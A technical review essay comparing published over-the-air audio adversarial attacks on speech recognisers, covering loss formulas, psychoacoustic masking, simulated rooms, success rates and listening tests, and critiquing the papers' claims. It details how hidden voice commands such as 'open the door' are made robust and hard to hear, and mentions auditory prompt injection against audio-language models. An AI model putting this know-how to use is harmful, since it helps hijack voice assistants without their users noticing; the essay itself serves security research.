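In *Metamorph* (2020), an attack on DeepSpeech, Chen, Shangguan and colleagues first investigated why Carlini and Wagner's examples fail over the air. They played the examples through a high-quality loudspeaker to phones half a metre away, in a chamber lined with sound-absorbing material to eliminate echoes. Every transcript still contained wrong letters, because the phones' microphones pick up some frequencies more strongly than others. Between 2,000 and 4,000 Hz, the response of an iPhone 8 varied by 6 dB and that of a Samsung S7 by 3 dB. The response curves of all four phones had a similar overall shape, though, presumably because manufacturers optimise these microphones for speech.

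They then measured an office, a corridor and a flat. At half a metre, the direct sound was much stronger than any echo, so the three places changed the recording in similar ways. At 8 metres, which only the office and the corridor had room for, the echoes were closer in strength to the direct sound. These echoes changed the recording differently in each place, in a way the attacker can't predict, and the examples never worked. The drop in volume does little harm by itself, since DeepSpeech gave the same transcript when Chen and colleagues only lowered a recording's volume.

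### Generate, then clean

Chen and colleagues call their design "generate-and-clean". The generating phase is expectation over transformation with measured responses in place of simulated ones:

minimise α · dB(δ) + (1/370) Σ_i CTC loss(h_i ∗ (x + δ), target),

where dB(δ) is the distortion in decibels, h_i is one of 370 measured responses and ∗ stands for convolution. The responses come from four public collections, recorded in places such as lecture rooms, stairways and a church, at distances of up to 3 metres. None comes from the office where the team later tested the attack. The responses include the effects of loudspeakers and microphones as well as echoes.

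This first version worked at up to a metre. At 2 metres it produced the exact target phrase about 60% of the time, and beyond that it never did. Even so, about 90% of the letters in DeepSpeech's transcription matched the target at 2 metres, and more than half did at 4 metres. If the errors were independent, 90% accuracy would leave a nine-character target such as "power off" intact only 39% of the time, rather than 60%, so the errors must have clustered in some playbacks.

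Chen and colleagues looked at the letters that failed. DeepSpeech had often given such a letter a likelihood of around 0.9 before playback but only 0.1 after it. They concluded that the perturbation was overfitted, meaning that it relied on details of the 370 responses that a new room did not share. The cleaning phase adds two terms to remove this dependence:

loss = L_CTC + γ · L_of − β · L_d.

L_d is the error of a second network, called a domain discriminator. The team sorted the 370 responses into 21 groups by room, device and distance. For each response, the discriminator receives DeepSpeech's letter scores and the spectral features of the recording as it would sound with that response, and predicts the group. The discriminator is trained to reduce its error, but the attack changes δ to increase it, which is why L_d has a minus sign. If part of the perturbation helps only in the church,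 it also helps the discriminator identify the church, so removing that part raises the discriminator's error.

L_of is a consistency term. It compares DeepSpeech's output for each response with its output after the attack has added some random noise:

L_of = (1 / MN) Σ_i Σ_n JSD(s_i ‖ s_iⁿ).

M is the number of responses, N is the number of noises, and s_i and s_iⁿ are the outputs without and with noise n. JSD is the Jensen–Shannon divergence, which is zero when two probability distributions are identical and grows as they differ more. If a letter depends on a fragile detail, noise changes it easily, which raises the penalty.

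"Cleaning" therefore means removing traces of particular rooms and devices, not audible noise. This cleaning made a large difference. The cleaned version succeeded every time within 5 metres and 90% of the time at 6 metres, which is twice the longest distance in the measured responses.

The longer range did not require more distortion, at least by the team's automatic measure, mel cepstral distortion. This measure compares the broad shape of two spectra over time, and lower values mean a closer match. It was 27 for the first version and averaged 25.2 for the cleaned one. Some of the energy in an overfitted perturbation produces effects that are useless in a new room, so an attacker can sometimes make the perturbation more robust without making it louder. Chen and colleagues did not include the first version in their listening tests or report how much each of the two terms contributed at long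 range.

### Making the noise plausible

The cleaned examples were still noisy, so Chen and colleagues made a quality version. They trained the perturbation again with two more terms in the loss:

η · dist(δ, N̂) + µ · L2.

N̂ is a recording of an unsuspicious sound, such as soft music, traffic, a bird's chirp or the original clip. The distance term compares the spectral features of N̂ with those of the perturbation. Chen and colleagues call the result "acoustic graffiti", which the listener may hear but should take for part of the recording. The distance term does not model masking, although using the original clip as N̂ would tend to put the perturbation at frequencies where the clip is already loud.

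The L2 term penalises the size of the perturbation and pushes many of its samples close to zero. The attack then sets every perturbation sample below 20 on the 16-bit scale to zero, which leaves those parts of the recording unchanged. (As printed, the rule would also zero every negative sample, so it presumably applies to absolute values.) The resulting perturbation is sparse, with its energy concentrated in part of the clip.

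Chen and colleagues tested the three versions in an 11-by-7-metre office, using nine pieces of music and eleven of speech. They played each example 100 times at each location. The table gives the share of playbacks that produced the exact target phrase when nothing stood between the loudspeaker and the phone.

| Distance | First version | Cleaned version | Quality version |
|---|---|---|---|
| Up to 1 m | 100% | 100% | 100% |
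| 2 m | about 60% | 100% | over 90% |
| 3 m | 0% | 100% | over 90% |
| 5 m | 0% | 100% | 50% |
| 6 m | 0% | 90% | – |
| 8 m | 0% | 50% | 5% |

The paper's summary gives a 90% success rate for both later versions, but at 6 metres for the cleaned version and 3 metres for the quality version. At equal distances, the quality terms lower the success rate by less than ten percentage points up to 3 metres, but by 50 points at 5 metres.

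Hiding the attack lowers its success rate even more when something blocks the direct sound. The team put a wall or a wooden partition between the loudspeaker and the phone and tried 20 locations. The cleaned version succeeded 85.5% of the time on average at 11 of them. (The paper gives this figure for "most" such settings, and the number of locations comes from a poster by the same team, *Room-Scale Over-the-Air Audio Adversarial Examples*.) The quality version did not exceed 25% at any location and failed completely at 11 of the 20. Chen and colleagues recommend the cleaned version for such conditions.

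Other disturbances also affected the quality version more. With background music at 50 dB, its success rate dropped to about 60%, while the cleaned version's stayed high. On the cheapest of the four phones, the quality version succeeded about 50% of the time, compared with 65% for the cleaned version. These comparisons understate the difference, because the team tested the quality version at 3 metres and the cleaned version at 5.

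Chen and colleagues attribute the loss mainly to the sparseness of the perturbation. This is plausible, since a phrase that depends on a small part of the clip is likely to fail if an echo spoils that part. But the distance tests used both quality terms together, so they can't separate the effect of sparseness from that of noise shaping. In another experiment, at 3 metres, the team varied one weight at a time. Raising either η or µ steadily improved the sound and lowered the success rate, and the team chose the highest value of η before success fell sharply. Both terms therefore seem to reduce robustness somewhat.

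The targets were also fairly easy. The team allowed at most one target letter for every five frames, or ten letters per second, and many of the commands were short, such as "restart" and "open the door". Packing letters more densely reduced the success rate and the audio quality. Qin and colleagues used full sentences as targets, which were harder.

### What the volunteers noticed

The listening study in *Metamorph*, with 50 volunteers, supports a narrower claim than the abstract's description of the audio as "imperceptible". In one test, the volunteers heard each original followed by an altered version and said whether the two differed in any way and, if so, whether any words had changed. After a ten-minute rest, they heard the originals again as a reminder. They then judged whether each clip in a random sequence of originals and altered versions was an original.

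| | Cleaned, music | Cleaned, speech | Quality, music | Quality, speech | Originals |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Heard no difference from the original | 9.7% | 2.0% | 12.3% | 9.7% | – |
| Heard a difference but no changed words | 99.2% of the rest | 98.1% of the rest | 99.5% of the rest | 99.3% of the rest | – |
| Taken for an original in the random test | 36.7% | 19.5% | 42.4% | 39.4% | 88.9% |

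The paper emphasizes its 99.5% figure, which means that listeners heard no change in the words, but they did hear a change in the sound in almost nine out of ten cases, even with the quality version. In the random test, listeners took about 40% of quality-version clips for originals, less than half the rate for true originals. That test is stricter than a real attack because the volunteers knew the originals, but "imperceptible" is still inaccurate, since most of them noticed the change in sound.

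Earlier over-the-air studies had also found that listeners often heard the noise but not the hidden words. In the listening test for *Robust Audio Adversarial Example for a Physical Attack*, between 32% and 56% of people heard something abnormal, depending on the clip, but nobody heard the target phrase. Even with a list of phrases to choose from, no more than 8% picked the right one. This may be enough for an attacker, because Chen and colleagues' volunteers blamed the noise on poor recording or playback equipment about 90% of the time.

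The quality terms doubled the share of speech clips that passed as originals, but raised the share of music clips by less than six points. If every volunteer judged every music clip, each version received 450 judgements, and a difference this small could be due to chance. Music already hides noise well because it is usually louder than speech. An attacker who uses music may therefore lose several metres of range for little improvement in concealment. Chen and colleagues still recommend the cleaned version with music for long distances, though they do not report success rates for music and speech separately.

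Some later attacks go further in making their changes sound like plausible noise. *Hijacking Large Audio-Language Models via Context-Agnostic and Imperceptible Auditory Prompt Injection* (2026) targets models that take audio as input and respond in text. It argues that simple filtering removes perturbations hidden by masking, so it doesn't use masking. Its attack filters the whole recording instead of adding a separate sound, which makes the result resemble ordinary speech in an echoing room. But the paper scores audio quality against an echoing version of the original, and someone who expected a dry studio recording might still notice the echo.

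### Hearing thresholds at every step

The other group, at Ruhr University Bochum, built its over-the-air attack on the psychoacoustic hiding that Schönherr and colleagues published in 2018. They attacked Kaldi, a recogniser in which a neural network estimates the small unit of speech sound in each frame and a separate search then finds the most likely sequence of words. The attacker therefore needs a target for every frame. Carlini and Wagner took these targets from an attack that had already succeeded. Schönherr and colleagues got them directly from the original recording with forced alignment, a standard Kaldi procedure that finds the timing at which a given text best fits a given sound. They needed no earlier attack, so they could begin hiding the changes at the first iteration.

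They hid the perturbation by scaling its gradient. At each iteration the attack does the following for every time t and frequency k:

1. It measures D(t, k), the level of the change made so far.
2. It subtracts this from the hearing threshold H(t, k) and adds a tolerance λ, which gives the room that remains: H − D + λ.
3. It sets negative values to zero and rescales the rest to lie between 0 and 1.
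4. It multiplies the gradient by the result, and by a rescaled copy of H.

Scaling the gradient lets the perturbation grow quickly where there is plenty of room below the masking threshold and stops its growth where there is none. It cannot push components back down once they exceed the threshold, as Qin and colleagues' masking loss does, so any excess tends to stay. Some excess is likely, because a change at one frequency spills into neighbouring ones and because λ permits it.

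The tolerance has a very large effect. The table gives results for speech after 500 iterations, with the files fed directly to Kaldi. The last column is the average excess over the hearing thresholds.

| Tolerance λ | Word error rate | Average excess |
|---|---|---|
| No thresholds | 2.1% | 10.1 dB |
| 40 dB | 11.1% | 6.5 dB |
| 20 dB | 36.4% | 5.5 dB |
| 10 dB | 92.7% | 4.7 dB |
| 0 dB | 138.2% | 3.1 dB |

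So hiding made the attack less accurate even before any sound was played through a loudspeaker. With λ at 20 dB and the target spread evenly over the clip, the word error rate was 64.3% and the excess was 7.0 dB. Forced alignment reduced both figures, since a phrase that fits the existing sound needs less change.

More iterations eliminated most of the remaining failures. Schönherr and colleagues tested 100 random pairs of speech and target, letting the attack run for up to 5,000 iterations. With the tolerance λ at 40 dB, which allows 100 times the threshold amplitude, only two pairs failed, and their summary's 98% success rate comes from this result. Even in the worst case they report, music with no tolerance, only nine of 100 failed. For audio files, then, strict hiding mostly requires more computing time.

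Schönherr and colleagues ran two listening tests on their attack. In one, 22 people typed what they heard. Their word error rate was 12.59% for the originals and 12.61% for the altered clips, and nobody made out any words when the perturbation was played alone. Like the 99.5% in *Metamorph*, these results cover the words people heard, not whether they noticed noise. In the other test, 30 people rated the sound quality of nine clips of speech, music and birdsong from 0 to 100, with the original for comparison. After excluding three unreliable listeners, the researchers found that the thresholds clearly improved the ratings. Listeners still usually rated the original higher, though for one birdsong clip they often heard almost no difference. Lowering the tolerance from 40 dB to 0 dB improved the ratings significantly, but lowering it only to 20 dB did not.

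*Are Modern Speech Enhancement Systems Vulnerable to Adversarial Attacks?* (2025) applies this adjustable tolerance, with the same range of 0 to 40 dB, to networks that remove noise from speech.

### The same thresholds over the air

*Robust Over-the-Air Adversarial Examples Against Automatic Speech Recognition Systems* (Schönherr, Zeiler and colleagues, 2019) puts a simulated room in front of Kaldi's network as an extra layer, so that the attack still works when the sound is played in a room. The attack draws a new random room after every ten gradient steps. In the hidden version, it also keeps scaling the gradient by the hearing thresholds, with a tolerance of 20 dB, so it optimises for robustness and hiding together from the start. The test for when to stop uses a response measured in a real room, which slightly favours the attacker, although the attack never uses that response to compute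 a gradient.

The researchers made adversarial examples from 100 eight-second pieces of music and played them in a laboratory of about 8 by 7 metres. Across four set-ups, the word error rate was 66% to 73% without thresholds and 81% to 88% with them, an increase of 10 to 17 percentage points depending on the set-up.

In return, the segmental signal-to-noise ratio improved by about 3 dB, which halves the relative power of the noise. This measure computes the ratio separately for each 16-millisecond segment and averages the results in decibels:

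SNRseg = (1/K) Σ_k 10 log₁₀ (power of x in segment k / power of the noise in segment k).

If a clip has a loud segment with power 1,000 and a quiet one with power 1, and the noise has power 1 in both, the ordinary signal-to-noise ratio is 27 dB. The segmental ratio is only 15 dB, because it averages the ratios of the two segments, 30 dB and 0 dB. The segmental ratio thus reflects noise in the pauses, where people notice it most. But it ignores masking, so it probably understates how much the thresholds help a listener. Schönherr and colleagues computed the segmental ratio after applying the same room response to the music and the altered version, which comes closer to what someone in the room would hear.

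At best, 3.7% of the utterances gave the exact target phrase with thresholds and 1.8% without. This difference does not show that hiding helped, because the numbers are tiny, the two results come from different set-ups, and the team had to discard some examples that were too loud to play without clipping, more of them in the version without thresholds.

The final version of the attack, published in 2020 as *Imperio*, was much stronger than the earlier one, which made it easier to see how much hiding weakened it. Schönherr and colleagues compared the attack with and without hiding in a room with a reverberation time of 0.42 seconds, using three lengths of simulated room response.

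| | First length | Second length | Third length |
|---|---|---|---|
| Word error rate without thresholds | 42.2% | 34.9% | 33.3% |
| Word error rate with thresholds | 70.0% | 62.7% | 69.6% |
| Increase, in percentage points | 27.8 | 27.8 | 36.3 |

The thresholds improved the segmental signal-to-noise ratio by about 2 to 4 dB, removing half the noise power or a little more, and some of the remaining noise was masked. But they also roughly doubled the word error rate, which is a large increase for that much noise reduction. Each condition had only 20 adversarial examples, too few for precise success rates. Four exact successes out of 20, for instance, would be consistent with a true rate from about 6% to 44%. The word error rates are more informative, and they rose by a similar amount for all three lengths.

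The group also played examples in an office, a meeting room and a lecture room, with reverberation times between 0.64 and 0.80 seconds and the loudspeaker about 2 to 4 metres from the microphone. Some examples still worked, including some played without a direct line between the loudspeaker and the microphone. Examples made for a wide range of rooms did as well as those tailored to a known room, and sometimes better. In all these cases, the sound that remained audible was unstructured noise. Ruhr University Bochum's article for the public, *How voice assistants follow inaudible commands* (2019), describes this noise as random static, although its title calls the commands inaudible.

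### Averages and the attacker's best example

An attack can succeed even with an average word error rate of 70%, because the attacker needs only one example that works. Schönherr and colleagues point out that the best strategy is to make many examples and keep the most robust. If only 3.7% of hidden examples worked, and each succeeded or failed independently, an attacker who made 100 would have a 98% chance of getting at least one that worked. For such an attacker, hiding mainly increases the number of attempts needed. Those attempts can take a lot of computing time, since *Metamorph* needed five to seven hours on a graphics card for a single six-second example. The attacker also needs a realistic room in which to test the candidates, and the best candidate may still fail in the victim's room.

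Hiding the perturbation made both attacks work less well when played aloud, so leaving hiding until last can't be the only cause. *Metamorph* added its quality terms after two phases devoted to robustness, whereas *Imperio* applied hearing thresholds in every gradient step. Any design can be expected to lose some effectiveness, because limiting the perturbation only removes options. The best hidden perturbation therefore can't beat the best unrestricted one in the rooms the attacker optimises for.

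The two results do not show which order weakens the attack less, because neither group tried its own components in the other order. The groups also attacked different recognisers, hid the noise differently (one disguised it, while the other kept it near the hearing threshold), and measured success differently (one counted exact phrases, while the other mostly counted words). Hiding can appear to help, because an optimiser does not always find the best perturbation, with or without hiding, and the real room may differ from the simulated ones. This happened when Protopopov played his examples to wav2vec 2.0 in 2026 and only the masked versions ever produced the exact phrase.

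## Does one integrated optimisation do better?

At least three published attacks include audibility in the loss of a single optimisation loop. All three produced working adversarial examples, so an attacker does not need a separate refinement stage. But nobody appears to have tested one of these attacks and a two-step attack on the same recogniser, so the evidence for integration comes from comparisons within each method and rough comparisons between papers.

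### A fixed weight from the first iteration

Szurley and Kolter (2019), in *Perceptual Based Adversarial Audio Attacks*, attacked a version of DeepSpeech with about the simplest joint loss possible, a weighted sum:

minimise w · CTC loss(x + δ, target) + (1 − w) · P(δ), subject to ‖δ‖ ≤ ε.

The weight w stays the same throughout. It multiplies the recognition loss, so a lower w puts more emphasis on hiding the perturbation. (The paper calls it α, but it works the opposite way to the α in other attacks.) The perceptual penalty is

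P(δ) = (1 / 2N) Σ_n Σ_k 10^(−0.06 θ_n(k)) · |δ_n(k)|²,

where N is the number of windows, δ_n(k) is the perturbation's spectrum at frequency k in window n, and θ_n(k) is the masking threshold there in decibels. Every extra 10 dB of masking makes the same added sound about four times cheaper.

Qin and colleagues' masking loss ignores sound below the threshold, whereas P penalises all added sound, with weights that depend on the threshold. Because P is a squared penalty, its slope shrinks smoothly as a component gets quieter, which avoids the instability of a penalty in decibels. The weights depend only on the original recording, so Szurley and Kolter compute them once. They then rewrite the penalty so that the optimiser never has to convert the perturbation into frequencies.

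They also keep the bound ε alongside the penalty. Qin and colleagues had not done this when they found masking hard to optimise from the start. With w = 0.8, the attack made DeepSpeech output "open the door" for all 100 LibriSpeech recordings they tried. It also succeeded on all 100 with w = 1, which removes the perceptual penalty. The joint loss therefore needed no preparatory stage for audio files with a three-word target and a greedy decoder.

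### Why the signal-to-noise ratio falls

Adding the perceptual penalty raised the average PESQ score, the automatic measure of speech quality, from 3.3 to 4.0. Meanwhile, the signal-to-noise ratio fell from 27.9 to 24.1 dB, which means the perturbation had 2.4 times as much power. (The results table labels the unpenalised attack 0, but the formula and the text show that its weight was 1. With a weight of 0, the target phrase would have no influence at all.)

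The two measures disagree because the signal-to-noise ratio counts only total power, which can be reduced by spreading the perturbation across frequencies. Suppose two frequency components affect the transcript equally and their amplitudes must add up to 1. An even split gives each an amplitude of 0.5, for a total power of 0.5. Then suppose the masking threshold is 40 dB at the first component and 20 dB at the second. P weights power at the second about 16 times as heavily, so the split that minimises P is 0.94 and 0.06. The total power rises to 0.89, an increase of 2.5 dB, but the poorly masked component is 18.5 dB quieter.

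Szurley and Kolter give the same explanation, and their spectrograms support it. Without the penalty, the perturbation covered all frequencies almost evenly. With w = 0.5, most of it moved to high frequencies, where people's hearing is less sensitive. This shift was strongest in the pauses, where no speech masks the perturbation. Evenly spread noise scores poorly even when it is weak. The perturbations in *TransferBreaker* varied in energy by only about 5% over time and scored 3.0 at 27 dB, close to the 3.3 that the unpenalised attack scored at 27.9 dB.

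So successful masking should produce a lower signal-to-noise ratio. An attack that penalises ‖δ‖² looks for the lowest-power perturbation that works, and any other working perturbation must have at least as much power.

Lowering w further raised the PESQ score to almost 4.5, the top of the scale, at w = 0.4. At w = 0.3, the transcripts began to contain errors. The weight of the penalty relative to the recognition loss rises only from 1.5 to 2.3 between those two settings, so a fixed weight leaves little margin between very good quality and failure.

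Szurley and Kolter conclude that at w = 0.4 a listener would hear no difference from the original, but they didn't test this with listeners, and PESQ is not a safe substitute. Wang, Guo and Xie (2020), in *Inaudible Adversarial Perturbations for Targeted Attack in Speaker Recognition*, applied Qin and colleagues' two stages to a system that identifies speakers. The masking stage made both PESQ and the signal-to-noise ratio slightly worse. Yet when 30 people judged which version sounded more like the original voice, they chose the masked one 69% of the time and the first-stage one 11% of the time. PESQ understated the quality of the masked audio in this test and could overstate it in others.

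The playback tests in *Perceptual Based Adversarial Audio Attacks* were small. Szurley and Kolter optimised over simulated rooms but played the results in an anechoic chamber, which absorbs echoes, so the tests covered the effects of the loudspeaker and microphone but not those of a room. They made three recordings at each volume. In another set-up, one loudspeaker played the original and a second, ten centimetres away, played the perturbation. The microphone was 15 centimetres from both. With a language model correcting the output, DeepSpeech produced the exact phrase in three of four trials.

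The error rates are hard to interpret, but they are probably counts of wrong words, not percentages. The paper gives an average word error rate of 0.5 for those four trials, which would fit two wrong words in the one failure. If the figures are counts, the single-loudspeaker attack averaged three or four word errors at moderate volumes, which is a failure for a target as short as "open the door". The abstract describes the attack as robust "in multiple environments", which goes well beyond these tests.

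### Rooms, offsets and masking in one loss

Ettenhofer and colleagues designed their 2023 attack as a direct alternative to the two-step method. Their compound loss is

loss(f(0 ‖ ((x + δ + g) ∗ r)), target) + α · β · p(δ),

where g is faint random noise, r is a room impulse response and "0 ‖" stands for a short silence added at the start. The masking loss p(δ) is an average excess over the masking threshold, as in Qin and colleagues' attack. The factor β is √(reference length / length of x), which adjusts the penalty for the length of the recording so that the same starting α suits short and long clips.

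Each iteration works as follows:

1. Add the random noise, which imitates background sound, to the perturbed recording.
2. Make eight copies and convolve each with a new room response.
3. Shift each copy by a random amount of silence, as Dörr and colleagues did.
4. Compute the recogniser's loss on the copies, add the masking loss, and update δ.

The room responses come from FAST-RIR, a neural network that predicts a response from a room's dimensions, its sound absorption, and the positions of the loudspeaker and listener. It is fast enough to simulate new rooms at every iteration, whereas Qin and colleagues drew from a fixed set of 1,000. To test the benefit, Ettenhofer and colleagues also optimised with smaller fixed sets. In simulated trials, perturbations optimised with new rooms each time produced "please open the door" 86% of the time, compared with 46% for a fixed set of 128 responses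 and 18% for a set of 32. Whether a fixed set came from many rooms or from different positions in one room made almost no difference, so the positions may matter more than the room.

They also refined Qin and colleagues' masking model by treating noise-like maskers separately from tones, which can allow a louder perturbation under noisy sounds.

The weight α changes after a streak of iterations that all produce the target phrase or all fail to. After 15 successes in a row, α rises by a factor of 1.1 (the description of the method gives 20 instead of 15). After 100 failures in a row, it falls by the same factor, though never below its starting value of 0.3. Under Qin and colleagues' rule, a single lucky or unlucky transcript at a scheduled check can change α, whereas a streak is less likely to occur by chance. The streak rule also raises α faster than it lowers it, since α doubles after about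 110 iterations of unbroken success but takes about 730 iterations of unbroken failure to halve.

### Four versions in simulated rooms

Ettenhofer and colleagues attacked a LibriSpeech recogniser from SpeechBrain, an open-source speech toolkit. They used 50 recordings, with four target phrases each, and tested four versions of the attack. The baseline and robust versions penalise the perturbation's overall size, and the other two use the masking loss.

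| Version | Found a working example | Word error rate in simulated rooms | Signal-to-noise ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| Baseline | 94.5% | 100% | 22.74 dB |
| Robust | 71.5% | 36.54% | 15.64 dB |
| Masking only | 95.5% | 100% | 7.06 dB |
| Robust and masking | 76.5% | 26.44% | 3.60 dB |

Applying the masking loss from the first iteration onward did not make working examples harder to find. The small differences in its favour could be due to chance, but the result is still evidence against the idea that an attacker has to postpone masking.

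Simulated rooms were the main obstacle, lowering the share of working examples by about 20 percentage points. The researchers conclude that it is hard to optimise for robustness and the target phrase in one step. This does not support Qin and colleagues' order, because their robust attack also includes random rooms from its first iteration. It only starts with an easier test, which is success in a single room.

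Longer targets were much harder to produce. The combined version always found an example for "please open the door", but only half the time for "their assumed character changed with their changing opportunities". The researchers had also used the short phrase to tune the attack's settings, which probably made that phrase easier.

The word error rates seem to count every failed search as 100%. For "please open the door", the robust version found examples for 98% of the recordings, and those examples had a word error rate of 10.67% in a separate table that leaves out the failures. Counting the other 2% of recordings as 100% errors raises the rate to 12.46%, exactly the figure in the main results. Removing the failures on the same assumption gives the successful examples for all four phrases an average word error rate of about 11% in the robust version and 4% in the combined one. The combined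 version therefore did better both at finding examples and at making them work in simulated rooms.

That result does not establish that masking helps robustness, because the combined perturbation had 16 times as much power relative to the speech. The difference arose because the masking loss does not penalise sound below the threshold, while the robust version's penalty applies to all of it. As in the earlier example with two frequency bands, a perturbation can be both stronger and better hidden. The comparison does show that a masking loss restricts a robust attack less than a penalty on size does. Because no version left the penalty out, we can't tell from it whether masking improves on having no penalty.

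The signal-to-noise ratio drops from 22.74 to 7.06 dB, which the abstract presents as an improvement. This drop is also far larger than Szurley and Kolter's 3.8 dB, probably again because noise below the threshold isn't penalised here. Szurley and Kolter's penalty decreases whenever the noise power does, even if nobody can hear the noise.

### What 25 listeners heard

Ettenhofer et al. asked 25 colleagues and friends to judge clips in an online survey, using whatever headphones or speakers they had. For most questions, each person heard two clips of each kind.

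| | Original | Baseline | Robust | Masking only | Robust and masking |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Called a single clip clean | 82% | 14% | 2% | 36% | 6% |
| Judged a clip identical to the original | 90% | 0% | – | 44% | 0% |
| Picked out the original from a pair | – | 80% | – | 80% | 86% |
| Average quality rank (1 is best) | – | 2.58 | 3.68 | 1.18 | 2.56 |

Masking improved the sound considerably, but the integrated attack hid its non-robust examples fairly well and its robust ones hardly at all. Listeners ranked the masking-only version first almost every time. They ranked the combined version about level with the baseline, although the baseline fails when played in any room. They called a combined example clean in only three of the 50 judgements, and never judged one identical to the original.

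Listeners identified the original in 80% of pairs for both the baseline and masking-only versions, but the match is misleading. If listeners can't hear a difference in 44% of the masking-only pairs and guess on those, they should identify the original in about 78% of all masking-only pairs, close to the observed 80%. With the baseline, everyone heard a difference but mistook the altered clip for the original in a fifth of the pairs.

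Every participant also transcribed one clip and wrote the original words correctly. Three heard other words in the background, and one of them, listening to a baseline example, recognised "please" from the target phrase. With about five people per version, this test could only have revealed a target phrase that was easy to hear.

### In a real office

Over the air, the integrated attack failed almost completely. In the small office, with the microphone half a metre away, the average word error rate was 94.80% for the robust version and 97.40% for the combined one. The recogniser often transcribed single words of the target phrase, but neither version ever made it transcribe the whole phrase. The robust version's error rate rose to 97.64% at two metres and 99.04% at three.

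The paper's table of these results appears to have two columns swapped. It lists 94.80% for the masking-only version and 99.95% for the robust one, and according to the caption, the robust attack did worst. But the text gives 94.80% and 97.40% for the two versions trained with room responses, and two other tables list 94.80% for the robust attack. If the columns are swapped, training with room responses helped slightly, as one would expect.

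Ettenhofer and colleagues then narrowed the range of reverberation times in their simulated rooms, which had been 0.2 to 0.8 seconds. Reverberation time is how long an echo takes to fade by 60 dB. They tried several narrower ranges in the office and kept the one that worked best, 0.4 to 0.5 seconds. The word error rate fell to 74.82%, and 8.4% of playbacks produced exactly "please open the door". Two of the 50 recordings worked in all ten playbacks and accounted for nearly half of these successes.

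To copy this procedure, an attacker would have to test in the victim's room or measure its echoes. The procedure also used the robust version without masking, so no hidden example from this attack has produced its target phrase over the air. Matching the room may not always help either, since *Imperio*'s examples for Kaldi, which applied hearing thresholds inside the optimisation loop, did about as well when prepared for a wide range of rooms as when matched to one.

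### Raising the penalty after each success

Protopopov's 2026 attack on wav2vec 2.0 was more successful over the air. Its loss is the CTC loss plus a masking loss weighted by α (λ in the paper). The masking loss is the square root of the sum of the squared excesses over the threshold across all times and frequencies, so one large excess increases the loss more than many small ones with the same total.

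The weight α starts at zero. Every ten iterations, the attack checks the transcript in each of its more than 700 simulated rooms and raises α by a fixed amount if the transcript matches the target phrase in every room. It never lowers α. The plan was to stop at α = 1, but the number of iterations needed grew roughly exponentially as α rose. Ten thousand iterations took more than two days, and Protopopov ended the search well before α reached 1.

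The playback tests compared perturbations at α = 0 and α = 0.15, both with all the simulated distortions and with one left out. Each table entry gives the result at α = 0, then at α = 0.15.

| Simulated distortions | Exact phrase | Word error rate | Hours to generate |
|---|---|---|---|
| All | 0% → 40% | 44% → 9% | 1.0 → 11.5 |
| Without the loudspeaker and microphone filter | 0% → 20% | 45% → 20% | 1.4 → 8.2 |
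| Without random time shifts | 0% → 10% | 83% → 24% | 0.5 → 5.0 |
| Without rooms | 0% → 0% | 86% → 87% | 0.3 → 1.1 |

Protopopov expected masking to weaken the attack but reports, as a welcome side effect, that it made the attack stronger. The masked examples were also less noticeable, though people still heard them as noise in the recording.

### Masking or more optimisation?

Protopopov played one adversarial recording ten times for each condition, so each row of the table rests on very little data. Repeated playbacks show how reliable one recording is in one place, not how often the method works on new recordings. If the two versions in the first row were equally good, all four successes would go to the masked one by chance about 4% of the time. The drop of 20 percentage points without the equipment filter is a difference of two playbacks. That filter passes frequencies from 50 to 8,000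 Hz, and audio sampled at 16,000 Hz contains nothing above 8,000 Hz, so the filter can have changed little apart from the deep bass.

The word error rate fell sharply in all three conditions that included rooms, so the improvement is probably real, but its cause is unclear. The version with α = 0.15 was optimised for 11.5 hours and the version with α = 0 for only one. The shorter run seems to have ended when the phrase first appeared in every simulated room, which would leave the recording just past the decision boundary. The longer run continued to lower the CTC loss, with new time shifts at each iteration, and had to pass the test in all the rooms again before every increase in α. This would probably make the perturbation more robust even without a masking loss. The missing control is an 11.5-hour run with α held at zero.

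These effects are easy to confuse in other work too. In Wang and colleagues' two-stage attack on speaker identification, the success rate for male voices imitating male targets rose from 72.6% after the first stage to 98.5% after the masking stage. But the masking stage also added 1,000 iterations to the first 3,000 and removed the bound on the perturbation's size, and either change could explain the increase. *SoundBreak* (2026), on models that combine sound, video and text, suggests more directly that running time matters. Attacks optimised for a long time on a few thousand samples had success rates above 80%, while those optimised for few iterations on tens of thousands of samples stayed below 20%.

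There is some evidence that a perceptual penalty can help when the running time is equal. The attack in *Beyond Waveform Robustness* alters a learned representation of the speech and turns it back into sound, aiming to ruin the transcript. Its standard budget is 50 steps. Removing its perceptual penalty weakened the attack and worsened the sound quality. *Beyond Waveform Robustness* suggests that the penalty guides the search towards changes that still sound like speech after reconstruction. But raising the penalty's weight gradually weakened the attack, and lowering it made the attack slightly stronger, which is hard to reconcile with the result of removing it. The penalty discourages jitter and high-frequency energy but does not model masking.

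A masking loss could plausibly help in a room by moving the perturbation to times and frequencies where the recording is loud, since background noise is less likely to drown it out there. The condition without simulated rooms showed no gain, which suggests that this effect isn't enough on its own, but that run was too short to rule it out. Over the air, Ettenhofer and colleagues' combined version did slightly worse than their robust one, and *Imperio*'s thresholds clearly raised its word error rate. Longer optimisation over many rooms is therefore the simpler explanation for Protopopov's result. Testing whether masking itself adds robustness would require equal running times.

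### Two steps inside one loop

The two adaptive attacks are less integrated than their single formulas suggest. Nothing in Protopopov's optimisation pushes the perturbation to be harder to hear until the phrase first appears in all the simulated rooms, which took roughly the first hour of 11.5. Ettenhofer and colleagues start α at a value chosen to be small enough for an attack to succeed on any recording, however loud the noise, and α cannot rise until the first streak of successes. Both attacks therefore first find a perturbation that produces the phrase, with little or no weight on audibility, and then make it harder to hear, as Qin and colleagues' method does.

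Qin and colleagues switch to the second stage after 1,000 iterations, whether the recording was easy or hard, and at that point they also lift the bound and cut the learning rate. An adaptive loop instead moves on when a particular recording is ready, and increases its penalty in small steps. The attacker doesn't have to choose the length of the first stage, but does have to choose other settings, such as the starting weight and the number of successes required. Protopopov's rule also has no way to lower α, so if α rises too far for the phrase to return, the attack continues without success.

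Only Szurley and Kolter use the full penalty in every iteration. Their result shows that this can work, at least for a short phrase in an audio file.

### The comparison nobody has run

All four versions of Ettenhofer and colleagues' method use a single loop, and they leave a comparison with Qin and colleagues' two-stage hiding attack to future work. They could probably have included that attack. They built their method on robust_speech, a toolkit that Olivier and Raj (2022) describe in *Recent improvements of ASR models in the face of adversarial attacks*. Olivier and Raj had used Qin and colleagues' attack and published examples and source code, but left out its results because they were nearly identical to those of Carlini and Wagner's attack.

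The published figures allow only a rough comparison of the two methods.

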